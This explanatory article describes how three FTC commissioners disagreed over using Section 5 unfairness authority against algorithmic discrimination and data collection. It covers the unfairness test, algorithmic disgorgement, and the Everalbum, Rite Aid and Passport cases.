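# Noah Phillips, Lina Khan and Rebecca Slaughter on algorithmic harm and the powers of the Federal Trade Commission

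## Who were the three commissioners, and what could the FTC do about algorithms?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a United States agency that protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices and enforces competition law. In 2021 it had no statute written for algorithms. When a lender used software to score applicants, or a platform used it to decide what each user saw and paid, the agency had to rely mainly on a general law that Congress passed in 1914 and has amended since. Three of its commissioners disagreed publicly about how much that law allowed the agency to do. Rebecca Slaughter and Lina Khan wanted to use it against biased automated decisions and the mass collection of personal data. Noah Phillips supported much of the agency's ordinary work on privacy and fraud, but held that only Congress can change the law's limits.

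### The commissioners

Five commissioners run the FTC. Under the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914), the President appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The President also chooses the chair, who administers the agency.

Phillips, a Republican, had advised Senator John Cornyn on antitrust, consumer privacy and other legal matters. The Senate confirmed him on 26 April 2018. His official biography, the FTC's *Noah Joshua Phillips*, gives that date as the start of his term, but the FTC's *Commissioners, Chairwomen and Chairmen of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) gives 2 May. He left on 14 October 2022. Koenig (2022) reported in *Phillips Exits FTC As 'Consistent' Voice For Rule Of Law* that he had by then written an array of dissents and speeches questioning the analysis and legal basis for FTC initiatives.

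Slaughter, a Democrat and former chief counsel to Senator Charles Schumer, was sworn in as a commissioner on 2 May 2018, according to her FTC biography. President Biden designated her acting chair on 21 January 2021, as Orrick's *Biden names Slaughter acting FTC Chair* (2021) reported, though the FTC's chart dates her tenure from 29 January, when her predecessor's resignation took effect. She led the agency until 15 June 2021 and remained a commissioner until 18 March 2025. President Trump's decision to fire her led to the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*.

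Khan, also a Democrat, came from Columbia Law School and had earlier been counsel to the House antitrust subcommittee. The Senate confirmed her on 15 June 2021, and she became chair the same day. According to her FTC biography, she was chair until 20 January 2025 and remained in office until 31 January.

Khan and Phillips overlapped for sixteen months, and for almost half of that time Khan had no majority. The FTC chart shows two Democrats and two Republicans in office between 12 October 2021, when Rohit Chopra left, and 16 May 2022, when Alvaro Bedoya arrived. This is probably part of why the FTC did not issue its commercial surveillance notice, in which it asked whether it should write rules on data collection, data security and automated decisions, until August 2022.

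### Section 5 and the unfairness test

The relevant law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The first ban reaches somewhat beyond the other antitrust laws, and the second protects consumers. The Act exempts banks, federal credit unions, airlines and some other businesses from both bans, so Section 5 covers a car dealer's lending model but not a bank's.

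Deception is easier to prove than unfairness. The FTC has to show that a claim is misleading and matters to buyers, but it doesn't have to weigh the claim's benefits, because deceptive claims rarely have any. A vendor that advertises a hiring tool as free of bias without evidence could be charged with deception. But many complaints about algorithms don't involve a deceptive claim, such as when an applicant never learns how the software arrived at a score. In those cases, the FTC has to show that the practice is unfair.

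Under Congress's definition, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. For example, a company might keep its customers' Social Security numbers on a badly protected server, from which thieves copy them.

The FTC would start with the injury. Money that customers lose to fraud in their names clearly counts. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that a small harm to a large number of people or a significant risk of concrete harm can also be substantial. The standard example of small harms adding up is the pest-control firm Orkin, which in 1980 raised the fixed annual fee on 207,000 lifetime contracts. The increase cost each customer about seven dollars a year and brought the company more than $7.5 million.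 Trivial or speculative harm does not qualify, and emotional distress ordinarily does not either.

The next test is whether the customers could reasonably have avoided the harm. They could not inspect the server, and ordinary care would not have protected the numbers. They could in theory have hired a security expert before handing anything over, but under the 1980 statement such precautions are too expensive to expect of individuals.

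Finally, the FTC weighs the injury against the practice's benefits. Weak security saves the company money, and some of the saving may reach customers as lower prices. The agency must also consider the burdens of a remedy, including paperwork and reduced incentives to innovate. If a cheap repair would have kept the thieves out, the benefits don't outweigh the injury.

The commissioners did not disagree about any of this. Phillips (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, named action against poor data security among the proper uses of the unfairness power, with the FTC's case against the credit bureau Equifax as his example. The same test is harder to apply to a scoring algorithm. A borrower who pays more because of a model's error has lost money, but it is difficult to put a figure on the loss of someone who sees fewer job advertisements or dislikes being tracked.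 It is easier to show that people could not avoid the harm, since they can hardly guard against a score they do not know exists. A company would mainly defend itself by pointing to the benefits, because automated decisions can be cheaper and faster than human ones.

### How the test came about

The 1914 Act banned only unfair methods of competition. Congress deliberately left "unfair" undefined because listing every bad practice would be, in the words of a conference report that year, "an endless task". In 1938 the Wheeler-Lea Amendment added a ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices, so that the FTC could protect consumers directly as well as through antitrust. For the next 25 years, the agency made little use of the ban on unfair practices. J. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, recalls in his history of the doctrine that the agency used to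 write "unfair and deceptive" as if the two words meant the same thing.

In 1964, while making a rule on cigarette advertising, the FTC named three criteria of unfairness: whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in an unrelated case, *Sperry & Hutchinson*, but cited the criteria with apparent approval. The FTC then took the position that meeting any one of them was enough to make a practice unfair.

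The FTC then made several ambitious proposals. One would have required advertisers of over-the-counter drugs to use the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration prescribed for labels. The FTC argued that the labelling rules were public policy, and did not consider whether other wording hurt anyone. Another proposal would have banned all advertising to children. The chairman, Michael Pertschuk, suggested that the FTC might even use its unfairness power against polluters and tax cheats. The *Washington Post* called the agency the "National Nanny". Congress withheld the FTC's funding, closing it for several days in 1980, and passed a law, still in force, that bans the children's advertising rule.

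In December 1980 all five commissioners, including Pertschuk, signed the policy statement that set out the modern test for unfairness. They made consumer injury the main question and dropped immorality as an independent ground. Public policy would serve mostly as evidence of injury, although the FTC could still rely on it alone where the policy was clear and well established. Congress ended that option in 1994, when it wrote the test into the Act. The agency may still consider established public policies as evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for a finding of unfairness.

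Beales tells this as a story of abuse and repentance, and some of his adjectives ("absurd", "dangerous") are those of a critic, but his outline of events matches the FTC's own documents. Phillips cited Beales's history and concluded that Congress had deliberately restricted the agency. One could also draw a different lesson from the same record. Congress chose open wording in 1914 because it expected businesses to invent practices that no list could anticipate, and in 1994 it narrowed the standard without replacing it with a list.

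### Orders, money and rules

Even a clear violation of Section 5 seldom costs a company money the first time. In the ordinary procedure the FTC issues a complaint, holds a hearing and, if it wins, orders the company to stop. Civil penalties come only if the company later breaks the order. (There is an exception for a company that knowingly does what the FTC has already condemned in a litigated order against somebody else.)

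For decades the agency had a way around this. Section 13(b) of the Act lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, and many appeals courts had agreed that a judge could also order restitution, which returns money to victims, or disgorgement, which takes away the wrongdoer's profits. The Supreme Court ended the practice on 22 April 2021, while Slaughter was acting chair, in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021, summarized on Justia). The case concerned Scott Tucker, a payday lender under an order to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the power to seek injunctions does not include the power to collect money.

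The FTC lost one of its most frequently used tools. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes the slower route that remains. The agency must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own proceedings. It must then sue in federal court within three years of the violation and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". That burden is manageable against a swindler, but meeting it looks close to hopeless against the owner of a biased scoring model, whose designers may not have known about the bias.

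The *AMG* ruling left penalties for breaking FTC rules untouched, and so rules became more attractive. To write a general rule against unfair or deceptive practices, the agency must use Section 18 rulemaking, a procedure that Congress created in 1975. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it runs as follows:

1. The FTC publishes an advance notice describing the subject, its aims and the alternatives it is considering. It invites comments and sends the notice to the responsible committees of both houses of Congress.
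2. The agency decides whether it has reason to believe that the practices are "prevalent". It may reach that conclusion only if it has already issued cease-and-desist orders about them, or if other information points to a widespread pattern.
3. It sends the proposed rule to the committees, waits thirty days, and publishes the exact text with its reasons.
4. The public comments in writing, and a presiding officer holds an informal hearing. Where important facts are in dispute, interested parties may submit rebuttals and cross-examine witnesses to the extent that the FTC finds necessary.
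5. The FTC issues the final rule, with a statement on how common the practices are, why they are unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will do to the economy, small businesses included.
6. Opponents have sixty days to go to a federal appeals court, which can strike the rule down if substantial evidence in the record does not support it.

The prevalence requirement stops the agency from making a rule because of one company's misconduct. It also makes new technology harder to regulate, because a practice may do harm well before anyone can document a pattern.

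A finished rule lets the FTC seek civil penalties for a company's first violation, which Section 5 alone does not. The rule serves as a first warning because it specifically identifies the forbidden practice. A company that breaks the rule, knowing or having good reason to know that it forbids the conduct, owes up to $10,000 per violation in the Act's text, before adjustment for inflation. The 1975 procedure applies only to the consumer half of Section 5. Congress did not change whatever power the FTC has to make rules on unfair methods of competition.

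### The terms of discrimination law

Much of the argument about algorithms concerned bias. In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Clear examples are an employer who refuses to consider women for a job and a lender whose software subtracts points for an applicant's race.

Disparate impact means that a neutral policy disadvantages a protected group more than others, whatever its author intended. Phillips gave the example of a height requirement that results in fewer women being hired. A credit model that uses no data on race can still have a disparate impact if it relies on postcodes in a segregated city. People suspect this kind of bias most often in algorithms, and some civil rights statutes do not prohibit it.

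The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the federal law against discrimination in lending, and the FTC enforces it against some lenders and dealers. The act protects applicants on grounds including race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and receipt of public assistance. In October 2022, Phillips wrote a dissent in the Passport case, which concerned a car dealership group. The Supreme Court had never ruled directly on whether ECOA covers disparate impact, but Phillips knew of no court that had rejected the idea.

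ECOA covers only credit. To act against an algorithm that ranks tenants, sets insurance prices or recommends songs, the FTC needed authority from another law, and Section 5 was the obvious candidate.

### Acting without Congress

All three commissioners wanted Congress to pass a privacy law. In autumn 2021, the FTC under Khan asked for one in a report to Congress, along with money for at least 100 more staff, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Reports to Congress on Data Security and Privacy Priorities* (2021). Phillips made his own appeal in *FTC must leave privacy legislating to Congress*, an opinion article he wrote with two senior Republican legislators, Wicker and McMorris Rodgers. He was in less of a hurry than his colleagues. Next TV's *FTC's Phillips* reports that he told an interviewer Congress should first identify the problems it was trying to solve.

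They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Khan (2021), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, called the agency the country's "de facto enforcer" on privacy and data security. Slaughter (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, wanted it to begin a Section 18 rulemaking on data abuses immediately. She compared bringing cases one at a time to mopping the floor under a leaking roof. Phillips supported bringing cases. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Should Ramp Up Tech Privacy Action, Departing Phillips Says* (2022) reported that in August 2022 he called for a "high pace of enforcement" and held up the FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook as a model. But he opposed a general rule, and Slaughter quoted his concern that it might replace "market preferences with regulatory fiat".

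Slaughter answered that the data market did not reflect preferences, because a few large intermediaries dominated it and consumers had no meaningful choice about how companies used their information. Under the unfairness test, this is a claim that people cannot reasonably avoid the injury. She also accepted that a rule "cannot make otherwise legal conduct illegal", so her case for rulemaking depended on how much of the ordinary collection and scoring of personal data Section 5 already prohibited.

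## What harms did Slaughter and Khan see in algorithms, and what did they propose?

Slaughter set out her views most fully in August 2021, four months after the *AMG* ruling, in a paper with two members of her staff. *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021) described six kinds of harm. Faulty inputs, faulty conclusions and a failure to test are mistakes in building a system. Proxy discrimination, "surveillance capitalism" and harm to competition can also come from systems that work as their owners want. Few of these problems are new, but Slaughter worried that software can spread a bias widely while hiding it, because people assume that a computer is neutral.

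### Mistakes in design

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is an example of faulty inputs. The company trained it on past résumés, most of them from men, and the tool learned to favor men. Its engineers could not fix the problem, and Amazon dropped the tool before using it. The FTC would have a weak case against Amazon because the tool injured no one. The International Baccalaureate did use its algorithm, after the pandemic stopped its exams in 2020. The algorithm predicted students' marks partly from their schools' past results, so a strong student at a weak school could lose marks because of how earlier students had done. Some students reportedly lost scholarships or university places.

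Sometimes the data are accurate but don't support the conclusion. One company offered to use a thirty-second video to score job applicants on more than sixty traits, including "resourceful" and "cultured". Yet a review of over a thousand studies found that facial movements alone don't reliably show what people feel. Slaughter and colleagues compared such products to handwriting analysis and lie detectors, and added that the products may disadvantage applicants with disabilities.

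The paper's most detailed example of a failure to test is a health-care algorithm meant to find chronically ill patients who needed extra care. It scored each patient's risk by past medical spending, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. If two patients are equally ill, but one had $10,000 of treatment last year and the other $7,000, the software would rank the first as needing more care. Black patients had lower spending than equally sick white patients for reasons unrelated to their health, so the software ranked them too low, and it didn't need data on race to do so.

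Ziad Obermeyer and other researchers found the problem by comparing about 40,000 white and 6,000 Black patients at one hospital over two years. Black patients had more chronic diseases than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients flagged for extra care by more than half. The manufacturer then worked with them on a correction that reduced the bias by 84%.

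The correction matters for the unfairness test because it suggests the algorithm's benefits did not depend on the bias. The researchers could find the bias only because they had both patients' records and their scores, a combination outsiders seldom have. Slaughter and colleagues had no reason to think anyone intended the harm. They argued that the manufacturer should have questioned the use of spending as a measure of need before releasing the algorithm, and that regular checks of the results might have caught the flaw years earlier.

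Most of the paper's examples came from researchers, journalists and other agencies. These examples are good evidence that the harms occur, but they don't show whether the FTC could have proved a violation of Section 5.

### Harms from systems that work

In proxy discrimination, a system relies on seemingly neutral facts that stand in for race, sex or another protected characteristic. The federal housing department alleged that Facebook did this with a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser supplied a list of its best customers, and Facebook found other users with similar "likes", locations, purchases and other data. According to the department, the resulting groups aligned with protected characteristics, so the tool excluded people from housing advertisements much as a deliberately discriminatory advertiser would.

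This can happen even when the advertiser doesn't want it. In one experiment, researchers requested the same audience for three job ads. The ad for a lumber job reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, the ad for a supermarket job reached one that was 85% female, and the ad for a taxi job reached one that was 75% Black.

Evidence from lending supports Slaughter's side less clearly. A study of home-purchase loans found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest than other borrowers when they dealt with a lender face to face, and 5.3 more with online lenders' algorithms. The algorithms still discriminated, but less than people did, and a company could reasonably present that as a benefit. Slaughter and colleagues acknowledged the improvement but held that proxy discrimination should create legal liability even when nobody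 intended it, a position that Phillips would dispute.

"Surveillance capitalism" is the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's name for a business model in which companies collect huge amounts of personal data to capture and sell people's attention. The paper's main example is YouTube, where researchers found that recommendations were likely to lead toddlers from harmless videos to disturbing ones. Surveillance capitalism is the loosest of the six categories because Slaughter included misinformation, radicalisation, poor mental health and loss of choice in it, and each would need its own proof of injury.

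The paper's examples of harm to competition are more precise. In 2015 the Justice Department charged online poster sellers who had agreed to fix prices and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Algorithms can also set a different price for each customer. The recruitment site ZipRecruiter replaced a flat $99 fee with prices based on customers' answers to a survey, and its profits rose by 84%. Most customers paid less than before, as the paper conceded, but a better algorithm might charge each customer the most they would pay.

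### Slaughter's tools

The FTC needed only its power over deception to challenge unsupported claims about what AI can do, but many other cases would have to rely on its power over unfairness. Slaughter and colleagues suggested using that power against companies that secretly collect sensitive data to feed an algorithm, or that exclude people from an opportunity because of a protected characteristic. They called it "an imperfect tool". Defining the injury a disparate outcome causes is already complicated, and the rest of the unfairness test adds further hurdles. They did not work through the test for any of their main examples.

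Its proposal on credit was more practical. The rules under ECOA generally forbid lenders outside the mortgage market to ask about race or sex. This is meant to prevent discrimination, but it also makes it hard for lenders to check their results for it. LinkedIn had the same problem with its search engine, which suggested "Stephan Williams" to people looking for "Stephanie Williams" but did not suggest female names to people looking for common male ones. The company first denied any bias. An executive later explained that because the software ignored gender, LinkedIn could not use gender to check the software's results.

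ECOA's rules let lenders collect the data to test themselves, but very few do. Slaughter guessed that most lenders feared creating evidence of their own bias. She wanted enforcers to treat self-testing and any resulting changes as a strong sign of good faith, and failure to test as a sign of indifference.

The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. One such study covered major internet providers. In *Wait But Why?*, Slaughter (2021) reported that the providers combined their own records with data from brokers and sorted customers into groups with names such as "viewership-gay", "Jewish", "Asian Achievers" and "last income decile". Advertisers could use these groups to target people by sensitive characteristics, though the findings didn't show how often they had used them to deny anyone a job or a loan.

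### Everalbum and algorithmic disgorgement

The paper's most novel tool was algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete both unlawfully obtained data and the models or algorithms built with it. Deleting the data alone may achieve little, because a trained model keeps working without the photos or records used to train it.

The FTC's case against Everalbum shows how the remedy works. The company ran a photo storage app called Ever, and in 2017 added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would apply facial recognition only if they chose it. But the feature was on by default, and until April 2019 most users outside three US states and the European Union could not turn it off. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

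Meanwhile, Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets, and used some of the results to develop facial recognition for business customers. JD Supra identified that business as Paravision. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without users' express consent;
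- any facial recognition models or algorithms that it had developed with users' photos or videos.

Phillips supported this, joining the FTC's 5–0 vote in January 2021 to issue the complaint and accept the settlement, and its 4–0 vote to make the order final after one commissioner had left. In early 2022 he sounded warier. According to AdExchanger's *FTC Commissioner Noah Phillips Addresses Surveillance Advertising*, he spoke of a "trend of rhetoric" about making advertisers get rid of algorithms built on "ill-gotten data". His votes suggest that he could accept the remedy for an ordinary broken promise, but it is less clear that he would have accepted it if the FTC's only complaint had been that collecting the data was unfair.

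Slaughter and colleagues based the remedy on the FTC's power to order relief reasonably tailored to a violation. No court tested that reasoning in Everalbum, because the company settled. The remedy had an obvious attraction for an agency that had just lost its usual way of recovering money, since a company may value its model more than the data used to build it.

### Khan's case against notice and consent

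Khan, too, was concerned with more than secrecy. In *FTC Chair Lina Khan Speaks on Data Security Rulemaking*, Khan (2022) granted that digital services had brought "dazzling conveniences", but said they had also made possible "persistent tracking and routinized surveillance". She and the heads of three other agencies later warned that automated systems affect people's access to jobs, housing and credit.

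American privacy policy had long relied on notice and consent, under which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they agree or go elsewhere. In an April 2022 speech, Khan called this approach outdated because people often have no realistic alternative to services they need for daily life. She wanted policymakers to consider substantive limits on what companies may collect. She also rejected the idea that free services require extensive tracking. AdExchanger's *The FTC's Lina Khan And Noah Phillips Discuss The Data Privacy Stalemate* reported her view that firms choose to make money by "vacuuming up data".

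Slaughter (2021), in *Disputing the Dogmas of Surveillance Advertising*, had made a similar argument in more detail. She cited an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 76 working days. She also gave the example of a flashlight app that sent users' locations to advertising networks. The FTC had charged the developer with failing to disclose this, but Slaughter doubted that disclosing it in the terms of service would have helped, since few people would have read them.

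Slaughter proposed data minimisation instead. A company would collect only the data it needed to provide the service a customer had requested, and use it only for that. The flashlight app could then turn on the light but not record where the user was. She said minimisation would not formally ban surveillance advertising but would "effectively disable it".

### The dispute over the word "surveillance"

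Phillips objected to the policy and also to the word "surveillance", which he said people had started using for what they used to call targeted advertising. "We're describing the same business conduct," he said, according to AdExchanger, but "applying a pejorative". In April 2022 he told a privacy conference that the word "sounds like J. Edgar Hoover and COINTELPRO", the FBI's secret programme against domestic political groups. He thought the word made people afraid of harmless practices.

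Slaughter distinguished online companies from newspapers and broadcasters. Both sell advertisers their audience's attention, but online companies also take data, which they use to build profiles and may pass to businesses the customer has never heard of. She did not object to advertising itself, or to placing an advertisement for running shoes beside an article on marathons. She also cared what the problem was called, because people who describe it only as a privacy problem tend to look for better notices and consent forms, which she thought would not address discrimination or manipulation.

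Phillips and Slaughter disagreed partly because they were making different comparisons. Phillips was right that online targeting was the same conduct as before under a new name, while Slaughter was right that it differed from television and print. The FTC's August 2022 definition of commercial surveillance as "collecting, analyzing, and profiting from information about people" doesn't help much, because it would cover a good deal of ordinary market research.

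The more important disagreement was about benefits. Phillips credited data collection and online advertising with "literally trillions of dollars in economic activity". Slaughter replied, in effect, that most of this would survive without tracking. She cited a 2019 study in which behavioural advertising raised publishers' revenue by only about 4%, as well as reports that the *New York Times* had stopped such advertising in Europe without losing revenue. She admitted that one famous newspaper's experience proves little. The 4% figure is also limited, because it leaves out gains to advertisers and consumers.

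### Khan's AI policy and the Rite Aid order

Phillips dissented from the FTC's June 2022 report to Congress on using AI against online harms. Khan made her best-known statements on AI after Phillips had left the agency.

In April 2023 Khan joined the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division in a *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. She said that AI could "automate discrimination", and that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The agencies traced the risk to skewed data, a lack of transparency and flawed design assumptions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal agencies commit to fighting AI-powered discrimination and fraud*. Much of this repeats Slaughter's list. In a passage of the statement quoted by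 the Daily Caller News Foundation, the agencies also warned that companies might break the FTC Act by using AI tools with discriminatory impacts, or by deploying AI before assessing and reducing its risks.

In a *New York Times* essay the next month, Khan added the competition argument that a few large companies controlled the data and computing power AI developers needed. In January 2024 she said that developers could not treat sensitive health, location and browsing data as free material for training models.

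The Rite Aid case put several of these ideas into practice. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. It compiled a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. The system alerted staff when it found a match, but according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), it produced thousands of false matches, some with people whose alleged offences had taken place thousands of miles away. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police, sometimes in front of their families.

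The FTC alleged that Rite Aid deployed the technology without asking whether it was accurate and did not track its errors afterwards. False matches were more likely at stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. Winters (2024), in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, noted that Rite Aid had also used the system disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods.

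Rite Aid was a much easier unfairness case than a biased advertisement would be. A public accusation or a search is a concrete injury, and customers could hardly avoid a system that the company did not tell them about. The FTC could also object to the missing safeguards without proving that discrimination is itself an unfair practice.

Rite Aid settled, so these remained allegations. The order banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it later used another biometric system to track people, it would have to tell customers when it added them to a database or acted against them because of a match, and investigate their complaints. The FTC approved the case 3–0. Phillips had left and both Republican seats were empty, so no critic of Khan's approach took part.

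### What became of the later orders

In September 2024 Khan announced five AI cases. All five commissioners, by then including two Republicans, supported the case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC finalized its order against the company in February 2025, after Khan had left.

The commissioners split over the case against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. The FTC charged that one of the tool's functions could turn a few words from a user into a detailed product review full of invented facts. The order barred the company from selling any service for generating reviews. Both Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. They objected that the tool had honest uses and that the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted a fake review written with it.

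In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review the previous administration's investigations and the agency's existing orders, and to seek changes to any orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, set aside the Rytr order. It concluded that the complaint had not established a violation of the FTC Act and that the order burdened innovation without good reason.

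## Can the FTC treat algorithmic discrimination as an unfair practice?

In March 2022 the FTC settled a case accusing Napleton, a group of car dealerships, of adding unwanted charges to customers' bills and charging Black customers more for loans. Napleton agreed to pay $10 million, a record for an FTC car-loan case according to Auto Remarketing's *FTC reviews 3 dealer group settlements after abandoning disparate impact*. Khan and Slaughter supported the settlement but wanted the complaint to claim that the discrimination was also an unfair practice under Section 5. Rohit Chopra had proposed this approach in 2020, when he called Section 5 a "gap-filler" for parts of the economy that civil rights laws don't cover. His concerns included biased algorithms. The four commissioners then in office deadlocked over adding the claim, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement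 Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, in which the agency abandoned the theory in August 2026.

The argument for the charge follows the unfairness test. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024) put it most plainly in *Joint Statement*, about a later dealership case. They asked a colleague who disagreed whether Latino buyers who paid more for the same product had suffered a substantial injury, whether those buyers could reasonably have avoided it, and whether charging them more than similar white buyers benefited consumers or competition. Buyers rarely know what a dealer charges other people, and it is hard to think of a benefit from pricing by ethnicity.

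Human staff set the prices in these dealership cases, but the cases matter for algorithms because the unfairness test doesn't require intent, which a scoring model doesn't have.

### The Passport case

The FTC first used the theory in October 2022, against the Passport group of dealerships, after Bedoya's arrival gave Khan a majority.

Passport's policy was to add two percentage points to the interest rate on loans it arranged. Staff could reduce or waive this markup if a customer had a competing offer or could afford only a certain monthly payment. They were supposed to record the reason on a form for other employees to review, but Passport didn't follow its own rules. The FTC alleged that between August 2017 and August 2020, Black buyers paid on average $291 more in interest than similar non-Latino white buyers, and Latino buyers paid $235 more.

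Differences in how often staff waived the markup could produce a gap of that size. On a five-year, $25,000 loan with a base rate of 5%, the full markup costs about $1,400. If staff waived it for 40% of white buyers and 19% of Black buyers, Black buyers would pay about $290 more on average, even if nobody at the company decided to charge them more.

The complaint had four counts. Two alleged deception about prices and fees, and another alleged that the markup policy violated ECOA. Count III, "Unfair Discrimination", alleged that imposing higher costs on Black and Latino customers was unfair under Section 5. Passport settled, agreeing to pay $3.38 million in refunds and to charge all its customers the same markup or none, according to Kelley Drye's *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness*. The vote was 4–1. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya called the unfairness count a "straightforward application"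 of Section 5. Christine Wilson, a Republican, opposed that count but supported other parts of the case. Phillips voted no, although he would have supported a complaint with only the other three counts.

### Phillips's objections

Phillips first objected on practical grounds that the unfairness count "accomplishes nothing in this case". It covered conduct that the ECOA count already covered. The FTC didn't need it to change Passport's behaviour, and couldn't use it to obtain refunds or a penalty.

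When Khan and colleagues later answered the same objection, they said that law enforcers charge people every day with several violations over one course of conduct. They thought discriminators should not have "effective immunity" under Section 5 just because they had also broken another law. This explains why the FTC may add such a count, but not why it needed this one. Still, the count may have added slightly more to the case than Phillips acknowledged. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) noticed that the complaint did not specifically allege that Passport had included its extra fees in the loans. If Passport hadn't, ECOA might not have covered the racial gap in those fees.

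Phillips's main legal objection was that Section 5 does not mention discrimination. When Congress bans discrimination, it uses the word and specifies which groups the law protects and in which settings. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment. Another statute protects workers aged 40 and over. Section 5 lists no groups or settings, and Phillips warned that under the majority's theory "there are no limits", so the FTC could even forbid treating customers differently based on their loyalty.

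This argument is strong, though "no limits" is an overstatement. The FTC would struggle to condemn a loyalty discount, because customers can often earn one and it benefits those who do. But the commissioners would apply the limits case by case, and a business couldn't look up in advance which groups it had to treat equally.

His next argument is less persuasive. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not just the actor's mindset, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. Phillips wrote that Section 5 fails this test. But Section 5's unfairness test is mostly about consequences, because a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury. If Section 5 were an antidiscrimination law, there would be a good case that it covers disparate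 impact, so Phillips still had to rely on his argument that it isn't one.

He also objected that the majority's theory left out the usual defence of business necessity. Under the Fair Housing Act, a disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a neutral policy has disadvantaged a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the policy serves a legitimate need.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

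Under housing law, a landlord wins if the policy has a good reason and there is no fairer alternative. Under Section 5, the FTC weighs a policy's injury against its benefits, so Phillips was right that it could condemn a policy that housing law permits. But the difference can also help defendants. The FTC has to prove that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, which a housing plaintiff does not. A company that rejected a fairer alternative might also win if its policy had large enough benefits.

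Phillips's best technical point was that Count III treated the effect of a practice as the practice itself. Passport's practice was its markup policy, and the higher cost to Black and Latino buyers was an effect of that policy. Calling the price gap the unfair practice let the FTC also count it as the injury and ask what benefits the gap itself had, and the answer was almost certain to be none.

Letting staff reduce the markup helped customers who brought a competing offer, and it may have encouraged lenders to compete. The FTC might still have won, because Passport could have kept the discounts and reviewed the forms. Phillips's point is a good reason to reject Count III as written, but the FTC could have avoided the problem by charging that it was unfair to give staff this discretion without checking the results, much as it later objected to Rite Aid's lack of safeguards.

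Finally, Phillips rejected the idea that Section 5 should fill gaps in antidiscrimination law. He argued that the supposed gaps were "lines drawn by the legislature", which had chosen to ban discrimination on some grounds and in some settings but not others. The history of ECOA supports this. The law originally covered only sex and marital status, and Congress itself added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976. The argument is weaker where Congress has never considered the question, because its silence about a new technology isn't necessarily a decision to permit everything the technology does.

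### The music recommender

Phillips warned that the majority's theory could make a music service liable for recommending more male artists than female ones. He admitted that it "sounds silly" to imagine a federal case over Spotify recommending Ed Sheeran more often than Taylor Swift, but he thought such a case would be possible.

The concern about music has some basis. Many services use collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar habits have played. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) investigated whether this method could strengthen listeners' existing preference for male artists and so reduce women's exposure.

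Under the unfairness test, the FTC would have to show a substantial injury to consumers. Listeners might miss some music they would have liked, but that loss is small and they can avoid it by searching for other artists. The women who lose plays and royalties have a more serious complaint, and they can't change the algorithm. But they supply the music, so the FTC would have to argue that they were also consumers of the service. The service would argue that listeners benefit from getting songs they like.

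That defence depends on whether a fairer system would be worse at choosing songs. Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, tested several algorithms on listening records from the music site Last.fm. They found that an algorithm could exaggerate the popularity of hit songs less than others did and still make equally useful recommendations. They compared male and female listeners rather than artists, so their result only suggests that a service could recommend more songs by women without becoming much less useful. Even so, the FTC would probably lose for lack of a substantial consumer injury.

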